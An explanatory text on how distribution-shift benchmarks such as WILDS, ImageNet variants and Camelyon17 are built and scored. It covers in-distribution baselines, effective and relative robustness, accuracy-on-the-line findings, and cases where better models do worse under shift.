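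The kind of source largely determines the kind of shift. Future years are always missing from the training data, so a split by time is domain generalization. Demographic groups are usually present but unequal in size, so they suit tests of subpopulation shift. In CivilComments, for example, a model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the domains are eight identities that a comment may mention, such as "Muslim" or "female".

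FMoW combines the two settings. A model classifies the use of a building or piece of land in a satellite image into one of 62 categories. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onward, but every region of the world appears in both periods.

When a dataset has few domains, the result can depend heavily on which ones are in the test set. PovertyMap, a dataset for estimating wealth from satellite images, covers only 23 African countries. Koh and colleagues therefore made five splits, each with its own test countries, and averaged the results.

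### Average, worst-group and rare-class scores

The same shift can look small or large depending on the score. On iWildCam, average accuracy fell from 75.7% for the training cameras to 71.6% for new ones, while macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. A species' F1 score combines the share of its photographs that the model identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so a rare species such as the ocelot counts as much as the empty pictures, which make up about a third of the data. Equal weighting suits conservationists' interest in rare species.

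For subpopulation shift, the usual score is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Koh and colleagues divided the CivilComments test data into 16 overlapping groups, with one group of toxic comments and one of harmless comments about each of eight identities. Grouping by identity alone could hide important differences, because a model could be equally accurate on comments about two religions while flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other.

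A worst-group score also needs enough examples in every group, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. This matters little for CivilComments, whose smallest group has 520 test comments. It may matter more for the Amazon dataset, in which a model predicts the star rating of a review and is scored by the 10th percentile of accuracy across users. If the model's true accuracy were 72% for every user and each user had 50 test reviews, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 64%.

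Small choices in the evaluation code also affect scores. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) follows the WILDS code and leaves out images from the region "Other" when computing FMoW's worst-region accuracy. For iWildCam, it averages F1 only over species that occur in the evaluation data. Two test sets with different species can therefore give different macro F1 scores even if the model handles any given species equally well in both.

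### Choosing the in-distribution comparison

Developers normally measure the effect of a shift by comparing a model's test score with its score on held-out data from the training domains. Koh and colleagues show that this comparison can mislead if the test domains are harder in themselves. Models trained on their GlobalWheat dataset learn to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. The training images come from Europe and the test images from Australia and North America. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where farmers plant more densely. If the test fields were planted more densely, a model would do worse on them even if it had trained on those fields.

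To separate the two effects, let $A(i,j)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on distribution $i$ and tested on distribution $j$. The ordinary comparison then splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{train},\text{train})-A(\text{train},\text{test})=\underbrace{A(\text{train},\text{train})-A(\text{test},\text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{A(\text{test},\text{test})-A(\text{train},\text{test})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}.$$

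The difference in difficulty can be positive or negative. If the test domains are easier, the ordinary comparison can hide a harmful shift.

The quantity $A(\text{test},\text{test})$ is expensive to measure, because it needs a full training set from the test domains. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to set up the in-distribution comparison:

| Setting | Training data | Test data for the ID score | Main weakness |
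|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | Needs a large labelled training set from the test domains |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | The model has to fit both, so the ID score may be too low |
| Train-to-train | Training domains | New examples from the training domains | Includes any difference in difficulty |
| Average | The ordinary training set | All groups together, for comparison with the worst group | Some groups may be harder than others |
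| Random split | A shuffled mixture of all domains | The same mixture | Includes any difference in difficulty |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but none of the ten datasets had enough data for it. Mixed-to-test is the practical substitute. The builder moves part of the test data into the training set and tests on the rest, ideally removing an equal number of the original training examples to keep the training set the same size. Train-to-train is reasonable for iWildCam because Koh and colleagues randomly split a large number of cameras between training and test, so neither group should be harder on average.

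The table gives their results for ordinary training. Scores are percentages except for PovertyMap, whose score is a correlation.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Score | ID setting | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal | Cameras | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumor in tissue | Hospitals | Average accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 |
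| RxRx1 | Name the genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batches | Average accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's laboratory results | Molecular structures | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads | Places and sessions | Accuracy averaged over sessions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Identities mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
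| FMoW | Name the land use | Years and regions | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth | Countries, urban or rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings | Users | 10th percentile of user accuracy | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete program code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 |

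The drops in this table are not comparable with one another because both the scores and the ID settings differ. On GlobalWheat, changing the ID setting roughly halves the drop. The model trained on European images scored 77.1% on new European images and 49.6% on half of the overseas test images, a drop of 27.5 points. A second model, trained with the other half of the test images in place of some of the European ones, scored 63.3% on the same overseas images. By this measure, the shift explains 13.7 points of the drop, and the other 13.8 reflect harder images. The shift may explain somewhat more, because the second model still had to fit European wheat.

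Results also varied widely between fields, which the averages don't show. On one session in Canada, training on overseas images raised accuracy only from 77.1% to 78.3%. On one in Arizona, it raised accuracy from 17.9% to 48.9%, which is still poor. Koh and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty there to strong contrast and to wheat heads hidden under leaves.

For FMoW, worst-region accuracy drops by 26.0 points in the train-to-train setting and 16.3 in the mixed-to-test setting. Another problem with the train-to-train figure is that the worst region changed from Europe in the earlier images to Africa in the later ones. Accuracy on African images alone fell from 69.1% to 32.3%. A label shift may explain part of this drop, since the African images include far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than those from elsewhere.

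Camelyon17's drop of 22.9 points also reflects more than a change of hospital. The 93.2% accuracy comes from new patches of the same slides that the model trained on, so the slide and the patient change too. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. That gain of 11.9 points probably underestimates the shift's effect, because one slide is a small sample of a hospital's work.

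The worst group in the CivilComments comparison may simply be harder. Annotators may disagree more about some identities, and the groups are too small to train a separate model on each. Much of the 36-point gap arises because toxic comments are a minority of the training data. When Koh and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 89.8%.

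The meaning of "in-distribution" needs checking in published results. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes using two of Camelyon17's three training hospitals for training and the third for its in-distribution results. A hospital absent from training is out-of-distribution in the usual sense, and using it as the baseline will probably make the performance drop at the official test hospital look smaller than it is.

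### Validation on separate domains

WILDS generally provides validation domains that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Developers can use these domains to measure a model's performance under a shift, and then choose settings and decide when to stop training based on that performance.

On Camelyon17, this choice changes the results a lot. When Koh and colleagues chose settings using new patches from the training hospitals, the model scored 98.7% on such patches and 65.8% at the test hospital. When they used a fourth hospital instead, the scores were 93.2% and 70.3%. The apparent drop is therefore 33 points under the first procedure and 23 under the second. The two procedures gave much closer results on the five other datasets where the team compared them. Koh and colleagues note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in-distribution validation to work better on DomainBed, a collection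 with fewer and more dissimilar domains.

Choosing a model by its score at a single validation hospital can also lead a developer to pick the wrong one. The ordinary Camelyon17 model averaged 84.9% at the validation hospital, and a model trained with a method called CORAL averaged 86.2%. At the test hospital, the ordinary model scored 70.3% and the CORAL model 59.5%.

Results at the test hospital also vary between runs that differ only in their random starting point. The standard deviation was 6.4 points over ten runs, so Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on Camelyon17, compared with three on most other datasets. With only one test hospital, developers who keep checking their test score may fit their method to that hospital. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn more generally that the standard procedure may leak information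 about the test data.

### Training methods that use the domain labels

If each training example has a label for the domain it came from, a training method can use that label. Koh and colleagues compared three such methods with empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method of minimizing the average error over all training examples.

CORAL adds a penalty when the network's internal features have different means or covariances in different domains. IRM, short for invariant risk minimization, adds a penalty when different domains would need different final classifiers on top of those features. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss $\ell$ on whichever domain is currently worst:

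$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{d}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The table shows the resulting out-of-distribution scores, with the same measures as before.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
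| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Outside CivilComments, only CORAL on iWildCam did better than ordinary training. On GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues tried only Group DRO, which scored 47.9% on the full test set, against 51.2% for ordinary training. Even on CivilComments, the methods' distinctive ideas contributed little to the improvement. Balancing toxic and harmless comments alone raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%, close to Group DRO's 70.0%. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains from CORAL and IRM to their code, which sampled the smaller groups more often.

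The comparison slightly favors ordinary training. Koh and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate for ordinary training and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties. On several datasets, including Camelyon17 and FMoW, they ended up selecting the weakest penalty they tried, which suggests that the penalties did not help much. The methods were also mostly designed for other situations. CORAL, for example, was designed for use when unlabelled test data are available during training.

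A later version of WILDS adds unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. According to the WILDS website, it leaves the labelled data and scores unchanged, so older results remain comparable. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark* (2021) tested several kinds of method that use the unlabelled examples and found that they had limited success.

### Datasets in which the shift caused no drop

Koh and colleagues also describe datasets that they left out of WILDS. One covers pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, under a policy that they oppose as racially discriminatory. The model predicts whether the person had a weapon. At a threshold that found 60% of all weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians whom the model flagged had one, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians. A model trained on the same number of examples, all from Black pedestrians, did no better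 for that group, at 13.1%, so a shift between training and test data did not cause the disparity. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

When models had to identify which kinds of object were present in BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, their performance did not drop substantially across changes of weather, time, place or driver. Earlier work had found drops in the same collection for harder tasks, such as locating the objects. On product and restaurant reviews, performance dropped only modestly for many of the shifts tested, including changes of year.

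Koh and colleagues rejected ENCODE for a different reason. In this dataset, a model predicts where a protein binds to DNA in a new type of cell. For a protein called JUND, average precision was 42.9% on new cell types and 54.1% on the training cell types. Models trained and tested on the same cell type reached 62.4%. The gap was therefore about 11 points in the train-to-train comparison and about 20 in the test-to-test comparison. The models could not fit all the training cell types well at once, even in-distribution, so the researchers could not tell how much of the problem came from the shift.

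Koh and colleagues chose all ten datasets because they have a performance drop, so WILDS can't show how often a change of hospital, city or year harms a model. They also chose the Camelyon17 test hospital because its images looked most distinctive, which makes its 70.3% a poor estimate of accuracy at a typical new hospital. The 84.9% at the validation hospital may be closer, although it is somewhat too high because they used that hospital to decide when to stop training. WILDS is better suited to comparing methods in cases where ordinary training is known to fail, so a developer would first need to check whether the shift they expect causes a drop at all.

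### Changing one recorded factor at a time

If the records are detailed enough, a builder can vary one recorded factor and hold the others fixed, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in StreetView StoreFronts. Changing the country to France roughly doubled the error rate, to 56.7%, while using an older camera added only 1.4 percentage points. Each test set has 10,000 pictures, so the camera's effect is barely larger than chance would explain. None of the four data augmentation methods they tried lowered the error rate in France by more than 1.3 points.

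Holding other factors fixed does not solve the problem of difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues did not train a model on French shopfronts, so we don't know what error rate such a model would have. If French shops display their goods less openly, or if Google's records of their business types are less accurate, some of the 56.7% error rate is not caused by the shift. Other researchers cannot easily check this because the dataset is not public. Even Hendrycks and colleagues had to delete each copy after 30 days, which limited the methods they could test.

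Their other dataset of this type, DeepFashion Remixed, tests how well a model identifies the items of clothing in a photograph. The 48,000 training images show clothes at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back, and without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these attributes. The score is mean average precision, which measures, for each type of clothing, how well the model ranks pictures containing it above the rest. A ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on images like those in training and 55.1 on average across the eight test sets.

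| Change in the test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6 |
| Clothes appear smaller | 39.4 |
| Clothes appear larger | 73.0 |
| Clothes mostly hidden | 41.2 |
| Clothes hardly hidden or not at all | 51.5 |
| Medium zoom | 48.7 |
| Strong zoom | 73.3 |

It is odd that the score falls by 26 points on unobstructed clothes, which should be easier to recognize, and that medium zoom does more harm than strong zoom. The model may depend on seeing clothes partly hidden, but the test sets may also contain different kinds of clothing. Average precision depends on how common each item is, so the score can change even if the model treats each picture the same way. Training a model on the same kind of images as each test set would help show which explanation is right. The design is also artificial in that few developers would limit their training images to a single viewpoint and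 size.

Testing one factor at a time can miss harm that appears only when factors combine. In FMoW, performance in Africa was among the best of any region for images from before 2013 and by far the worst for those from 2016 onward. Changing only the region would not have revealed this problem. The effect was weaker in PovertyMap, where moving to new countries lowered the overall correlation by 0.04, from 0.82 to 0.78, but lowered the worse of the urban and rural correlations by 0.12.

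The records may also fail to isolate the shift a test builder intends to study. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* pairs two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and Chest-Xray14, to isolate what it calls a sampling-bias shift, but it reports that the collections differ markedly in disease frequency, viewing angle and contrast. A drop in performance between them would show that a model transfers poorly, but not which of the three differences is responsible.

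### Hospital tests in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 scores are no longer the best on several WILDS datasets, but the baseline still performs much as it did then. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained the same kind of network on Camelyon17 and chose the final version using data from the training hospitals. The network correctly classified 96.6% of new patches from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the two other hospitals.

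Color explains most of this drop, at least for small networks trained from scratch. Laboratories stain tissue to make cells visible, and the shades differ between hospitals. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained on images from three hospitals had an AUC of about 0.998 on images from those hospitals and 0.754 on images from a held-out hospital. A standard procedure that recolors each image to match the stain of one training patch raised the held-out AUC to 0.984, without using any statistics from the new hospital. Standardizing the color channels of each image worked as well, at 0.987. Applying one fixed, random color transformation to all the images lowered the held-out AUC to 0.631, so the correction has to adapt to each image.

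A high score on Camelyon17 is therefore good evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar stain colors, but weaker evidence that it can handle other differences between hospitals, such as their patients. Koh and colleagues expected color to be the dominant difference and set up two leaderboards, one for general methods without color adjustments or pretraining and one that allows both. Anyone who compares results across the two leaderboards can mistake the effect of a color correction for the effect of a training method.

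Pretrained models have made the division more important. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses the official hospital split but builds its classifiers on Phikon, a model already trained on other data. It states that its results are not meant as a standard leaderboard submission.

*PRISM* (2026) tests eight large pretrained pathology models on all 20 ordered pairs of Camelyon17's five hospitals, rather than relying on one test hospital. For each pair, it trains a classifier on data from the first hospital and tests it on data from the second. It also measures calibration, which is whether predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time. Calibration depended mostly on the test hospital, so good calibration at one new hospital is weak evidence of good calibration at another.

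*PRISM* also points out that the test contains little independent data. Camelyon17 has 455,954 patches, but each hospital contributed only about ten slides, and the tumor patches are concentrated in two or three of them. A margin of error that treats every patch as independent will be far too small. Builders of such tests should use the number of slides or patients to judge how certain a score is, and prioritize collecting more of those over more patches from each.

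## Comparing the robustness of two models

Taori and colleagues use a two-model example to show that accuracy under shift is a poor measure of robustness. Model A is right on 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of images from a shifted test set, while model B is right on 90% and 76%. B scores one point higher on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while A's drops 5. B's small lead may come entirely from being a better image classifier in general.

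The size of the drop can also be misleading, because it varies with accuracy even among models that nobody tried to make robust. On ImageNetV2, for example, AlexNet's accuracy fell slightly more than that of the much more accurate PNASNet. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with ordinary models of the same accuracy.

### Effective robustness

Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model that scores $x$ on the ordinary test set. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats this baseline:

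$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

To find $\beta$ for ImageNet tests, Taori and colleagues measured both accuracies for 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, all trained on ImageNet without any step meant to make them robust. They converted each accuracy to its logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A straight line through raw percentages could predict accuracies above 100%, but a line through logits cannot. The fitted line is

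$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=w\,\text{logit}(x)+b,$$

where linear regression supplies the slope $w$ and the intercept $b$. Reversing the conversion turns the prediction back into a percentage.

As an invented example, let $w=1$ and $b=-0.6$. Subtracting 0.6 from the logit multiplies the odds by about 0.55. Model A's odds of being right on an ordinary image are 4 to 1, so its baseline under shift is 2.2 to 1, or 68.7%. Model B's odds on an ordinary image are 9 to 1, so its baseline is about 4.9 to 1, or 83.2%. The table adds two more invented models, C and D.

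| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under shift (%) | Drop | Baseline (%) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 5 | 68.7 | +6.3 |
| B | 90 | 76 | 14 | 83.2 | −7.2 |
| C | 90 | 82 | 8 | 83.2 | −1.2 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 10 | 68.7 | +1.3 |

C is more accurate than D under shift, and its accuracy drops less. But an ordinary model as accurate as C before the shift would have lost only 6.8 points, and one as accurate as D would have lost 11.3, so only D does better than expected.

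Effective robustness is harder to gain at high accuracy. With this baseline, a model that scores 98% on ordinary images should score 96.4% under shift, so it can gain at most 3.6 points of effective robustness, while Model A could in principle gain up to 31.3.

Taori and colleagues' line fitted the standard models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 ($r^2=1.00$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and well on ObjectNet (0.95). The fit was looser on the central frames of YTBB-Robust (0.83), whose categories do not match ImageNet's well. On ImageNet-A, which contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, Taori and colleagues needed two lines that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy.

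Measured values of $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 are small. An EfficientNet-L2 also trained on 300 million images collected by Google lost 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the baseline, so its effective robustness was 1.1. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images scored −0.2.

### Relative robustness

A training method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse on every test. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention brings. If $f'$ is the modified version of model $f$, then

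$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f).$$

Suppose the original model lies exactly on the invented baseline, with 90% ordinary accuracy and 83.2% under shift. An intervention that turns it into model A has an effective robustness of +6.3 and a relative robustness of −8.2. Another intervention raises ordinary accuracy to 92% and shifted accuracy to 86.3%, as the baseline predicts, so it has an effective robustness of zero and a relative robustness of +3.1. For anyone choosing between the two modified models, the second is preferable because it is more accurate. Effective robustness is mainly useful to researchers who want to know whether a method does anything that an ordinary gain in accuracy would not.

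The two measures can differ widely for models with adversarial training, which means training on images that an attack program has slightly altered to cause errors. Taori and colleagues tested such models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, where a model counts as correct on a video only if it is right on all the neighboring frames. They used accuracy on the central frames alone as ordinary accuracy. The models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. These results are plausible because neighboring frames also differ by small changes.

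Average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. On the first test, an ordinary ResNet-50 would have classified more videos correctly than its adversarially trained versions.

The figures of +6.7 and −8.5 describe different groups of models, because Taori and colleagues computed relative robustness only for variants of ResNet-50. The effective robustness of those variants averaged +4.3 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The two measures are linked by

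$$\tau(f')=\rho(f')-\rho(f)+\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f')\big)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

If the original ResNet-50 was close to the baseline, the average of −8.5 combines a gain of 4.3 points in robustness with a loss of about 12.8 points from lower accuracy on the central frames.

Some models avoid this trade-off. The EfficientNet-L2 with extra data had high accuracy and an effective robustness of +2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +7.4 on YTBB-Robust. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network with a modified architecture had an effective robustness of +22.7 and a relative robustness of +5.7.

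### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness only makes sense if ordinary models fall close to a single line, and general theory gives little reason to expect that. The classical results limit how far accuracy can change by a distance $d$ between the two distributions:

$$\big|\text{acc}_1(f)-\text{acc}_2(f)\big|\le d.$$

If $d$ is 0.2, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy could have anything from 70% to 100% under shift.

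Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a far more regular pattern. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, converting both with the probit, which stretches the scale much as the logit does. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in converted shifted accuracy that a straight line explains.

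| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, which uses ImageNet pictures | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
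| iWildCam | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |

On several of these shifts, including fog and FMoW, models stayed on the line when Miller and colleagues changed the model size, stopped training early or used only part of the training data. More data from the same source therefore improved accuracy under shift only as much as expected from the gain in accuracy without shift. Taori and colleagues found the same on ImageNetV2 when they cut the ImageNet training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size.

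Camelyon17, the tumor test with a held-out hospital, was the clearest exception. Among networks with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, or chance, to 95%. Averaging each network over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Miller and colleagues suspected that it arose partly because images from the same slide or hospital are similar. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, they replaced the varied test images with altered copies of a few originals, and accuracy under shift became much less predictable. Camelyon17 has a similar structure, since its many patches come from a small number of slides.

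Pretraining on other data sometimes moves models to a new line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned followed the same line as networks trained from scratch on FMoW, but a different one on iWildCam. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's photographs contain more varied camera angles than iWildCam's, which would help with new wildlife cameras but not with overhead satellite images. Measured against a baseline fitted to networks trained from scratch, the fine-tuned networks would show extra robustness on iWildCam. That is a fair description of the result, but the gain should be attributed to the pretraining data rather than to any method applied afterwards.

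### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified case in which the line follows from the mathematics. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and inputs are points in $d$ dimensions, scattered around $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other, with spread $\sigma$. The shift rescales the center by $\alpha$, moves it a distance $\kappa$ in a random direction $\Delta$ and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$:

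$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\kappa\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma.$$

A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ of length one is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. After the shift,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu'}{\sigma'}=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)+\frac{\kappa\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

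With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. This leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, classifiers that score 80% and 90% before the shift would score 72.2% and 81.5% after it.

The argument holds only if $\Delta$ is independent of the classifier. It fails if an attacker chooses $\Delta$ after seeing the classifier, and it can fail if pretraining data contain information about the shift. It also assumes that the shift preserves the shape of the data's spread. Adding equal noise in every direction breaks this assumption when the original data vary more in some directions than in others, as images do.

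Miller and colleagues tested that last point on CIFAR-10. $R^2$ was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. This is good evidence for their explanation of the noise result. But the proof covers only linear classifiers and very simple data, so it does not explain why the trend holds under fog.

Miller and colleagues also describe an explanation by Mania and Sra that depends on how similar models' errors are. Suppose a more accurate model correctly classifies nearly every image that a less accurate one does. If the shift does not greatly change how often such patterns of shared errors occur, the models' accuracy ranking will stay roughly the same. Miller and colleagues leave open whether this condition can be used to predict which shifts will show the trend.

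### When better models do worse under shift

Accuracy under shift can also fall as ordinary accuracy rises. For example, two kinds of animal might appear against their usual backgrounds in 95% of the training pictures but only 5% of the shifted ones. A model that uses only the background would score 95% on ordinary pictures and 5% on shifted ones, while a model that uses only the animal might score 85% on both. Between these extremes, the more a model relies on the background, the higher its ordinary accuracy and the lower its accuracy under shift.

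Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals on Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained from different random starting points and repeatedly retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, more passes tended to raise accuracy slightly at the training hospitals and lower it at the test hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other, which produced a wider range of accuracies. Among these classifiers, accuracy at the test hospital first rose with accuracy at the training hospitals and then fell.

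Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this reversal because of the models those studies compared. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as in a large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues. Using many architectures does not necessarily help, because different architectures can learn the same shortcuts.

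Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. These included Waterbirds, with its replaced backgrounds, and a natural test in which models classify research papers from later years. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common the problem is.

The shape of the plot suggests what kind of shift a test contains. Teney and colleagues take the first four patterns below from Wenzel and colleagues and add the last.

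| Pattern across models | Their interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | A mild shift, where general improvements carry over |
| Vertical line | Models are equally accurate on ordinary data but rely on different features, some of which fail under the shift |
| Flat line at low accuracy | A shift so severe that almost nothing carries over |
| No clear trend | Training does not determine which features a model uses, and ordinary accuracy varies too |
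| Falling line | Features that help on ordinary data mislead under the shift |

A single $\rho$ is easy to interpret only for the rising line. With a vertical line, for instance, $\beta$ would have to predict very different outcomes from nearly the same input.

The patterns also matter when developers choose which version of each model to compare. If they keep the version with the best ordinary accuracy, they may discard the ones that do best under shift, and a training method that helps only by giving up some ordinary accuracy will look useless. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions.

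Label errors can also cause a reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with nuisance features (those irrelevant to the correct answer) can be enough to make the correlation negative. This is another reason to check the labels before interpreting a surprising trend.

### Can a test that shows the line detect shortcuts?

Many researchers use domain generalization tests to check whether a model relies on spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the leading tests cannot show this. If models that fit the training data better are also reliably better under the shift, the patterns they learned evidently did not hurt them there. Salaudeen and colleagues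 derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on spurious correlations, and show that this trend disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition. The spurious correlation must reverse in the test data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

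Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to detect the tube. It could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A test from a second hospital would not expose this if its X-rays also came mostly from patients who already had tubes. A better model would score higher at both hospitals, so the results would follow the line.

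Salaudeen and colleagues recommend prioritizing tests without the trend. That makes sense for studying shortcuts, but it is too strong as general advice. A hospital that wants to know how a model will perform next year needs to test it on data from patients similar to next year's, whether or not the results form a line. Choosing tests that lack the trend also favors unusual shifts, just as choosing the WILDS datasets for their performance drops did. The argument also creates a problem for effective robustness, because the baseline is most precise on the tests that Salaudeen and colleagues consider least able to expose shortcuts.

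A rising overall trend can also hide a falling one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for examples on which better models do worse. They recorded which examples each of hundreds or thousands of models got right. Their method, OODSelect, then adjusts a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 for each example $j$ to minimize

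$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

The correlation is computed across models, between their ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted examples. The second term keeps the selection close to a chosen size $S$, and $\lambda$ controls how strictly it does so. Separate groups of models were used to select the examples and to test the result.

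In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them. In wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on 1,000 of the 6,122 images. Those 1,000 included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest had more bobcats in plain view in daylight. In PACS, a clearly negative correlation appeared only in subsets of about 250 of the 3,929 images.

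Three quarters of the X-rays can have a falling trend even when the whole set has a rising one. For example, if one model is 2 points less accurate than another on 77% of the images and 20 points more accurate on the rest, it is about 3 points more accurate overall. A negative correlation shows the direction of the change but not its size, so the harm on the larger subset could be slight.

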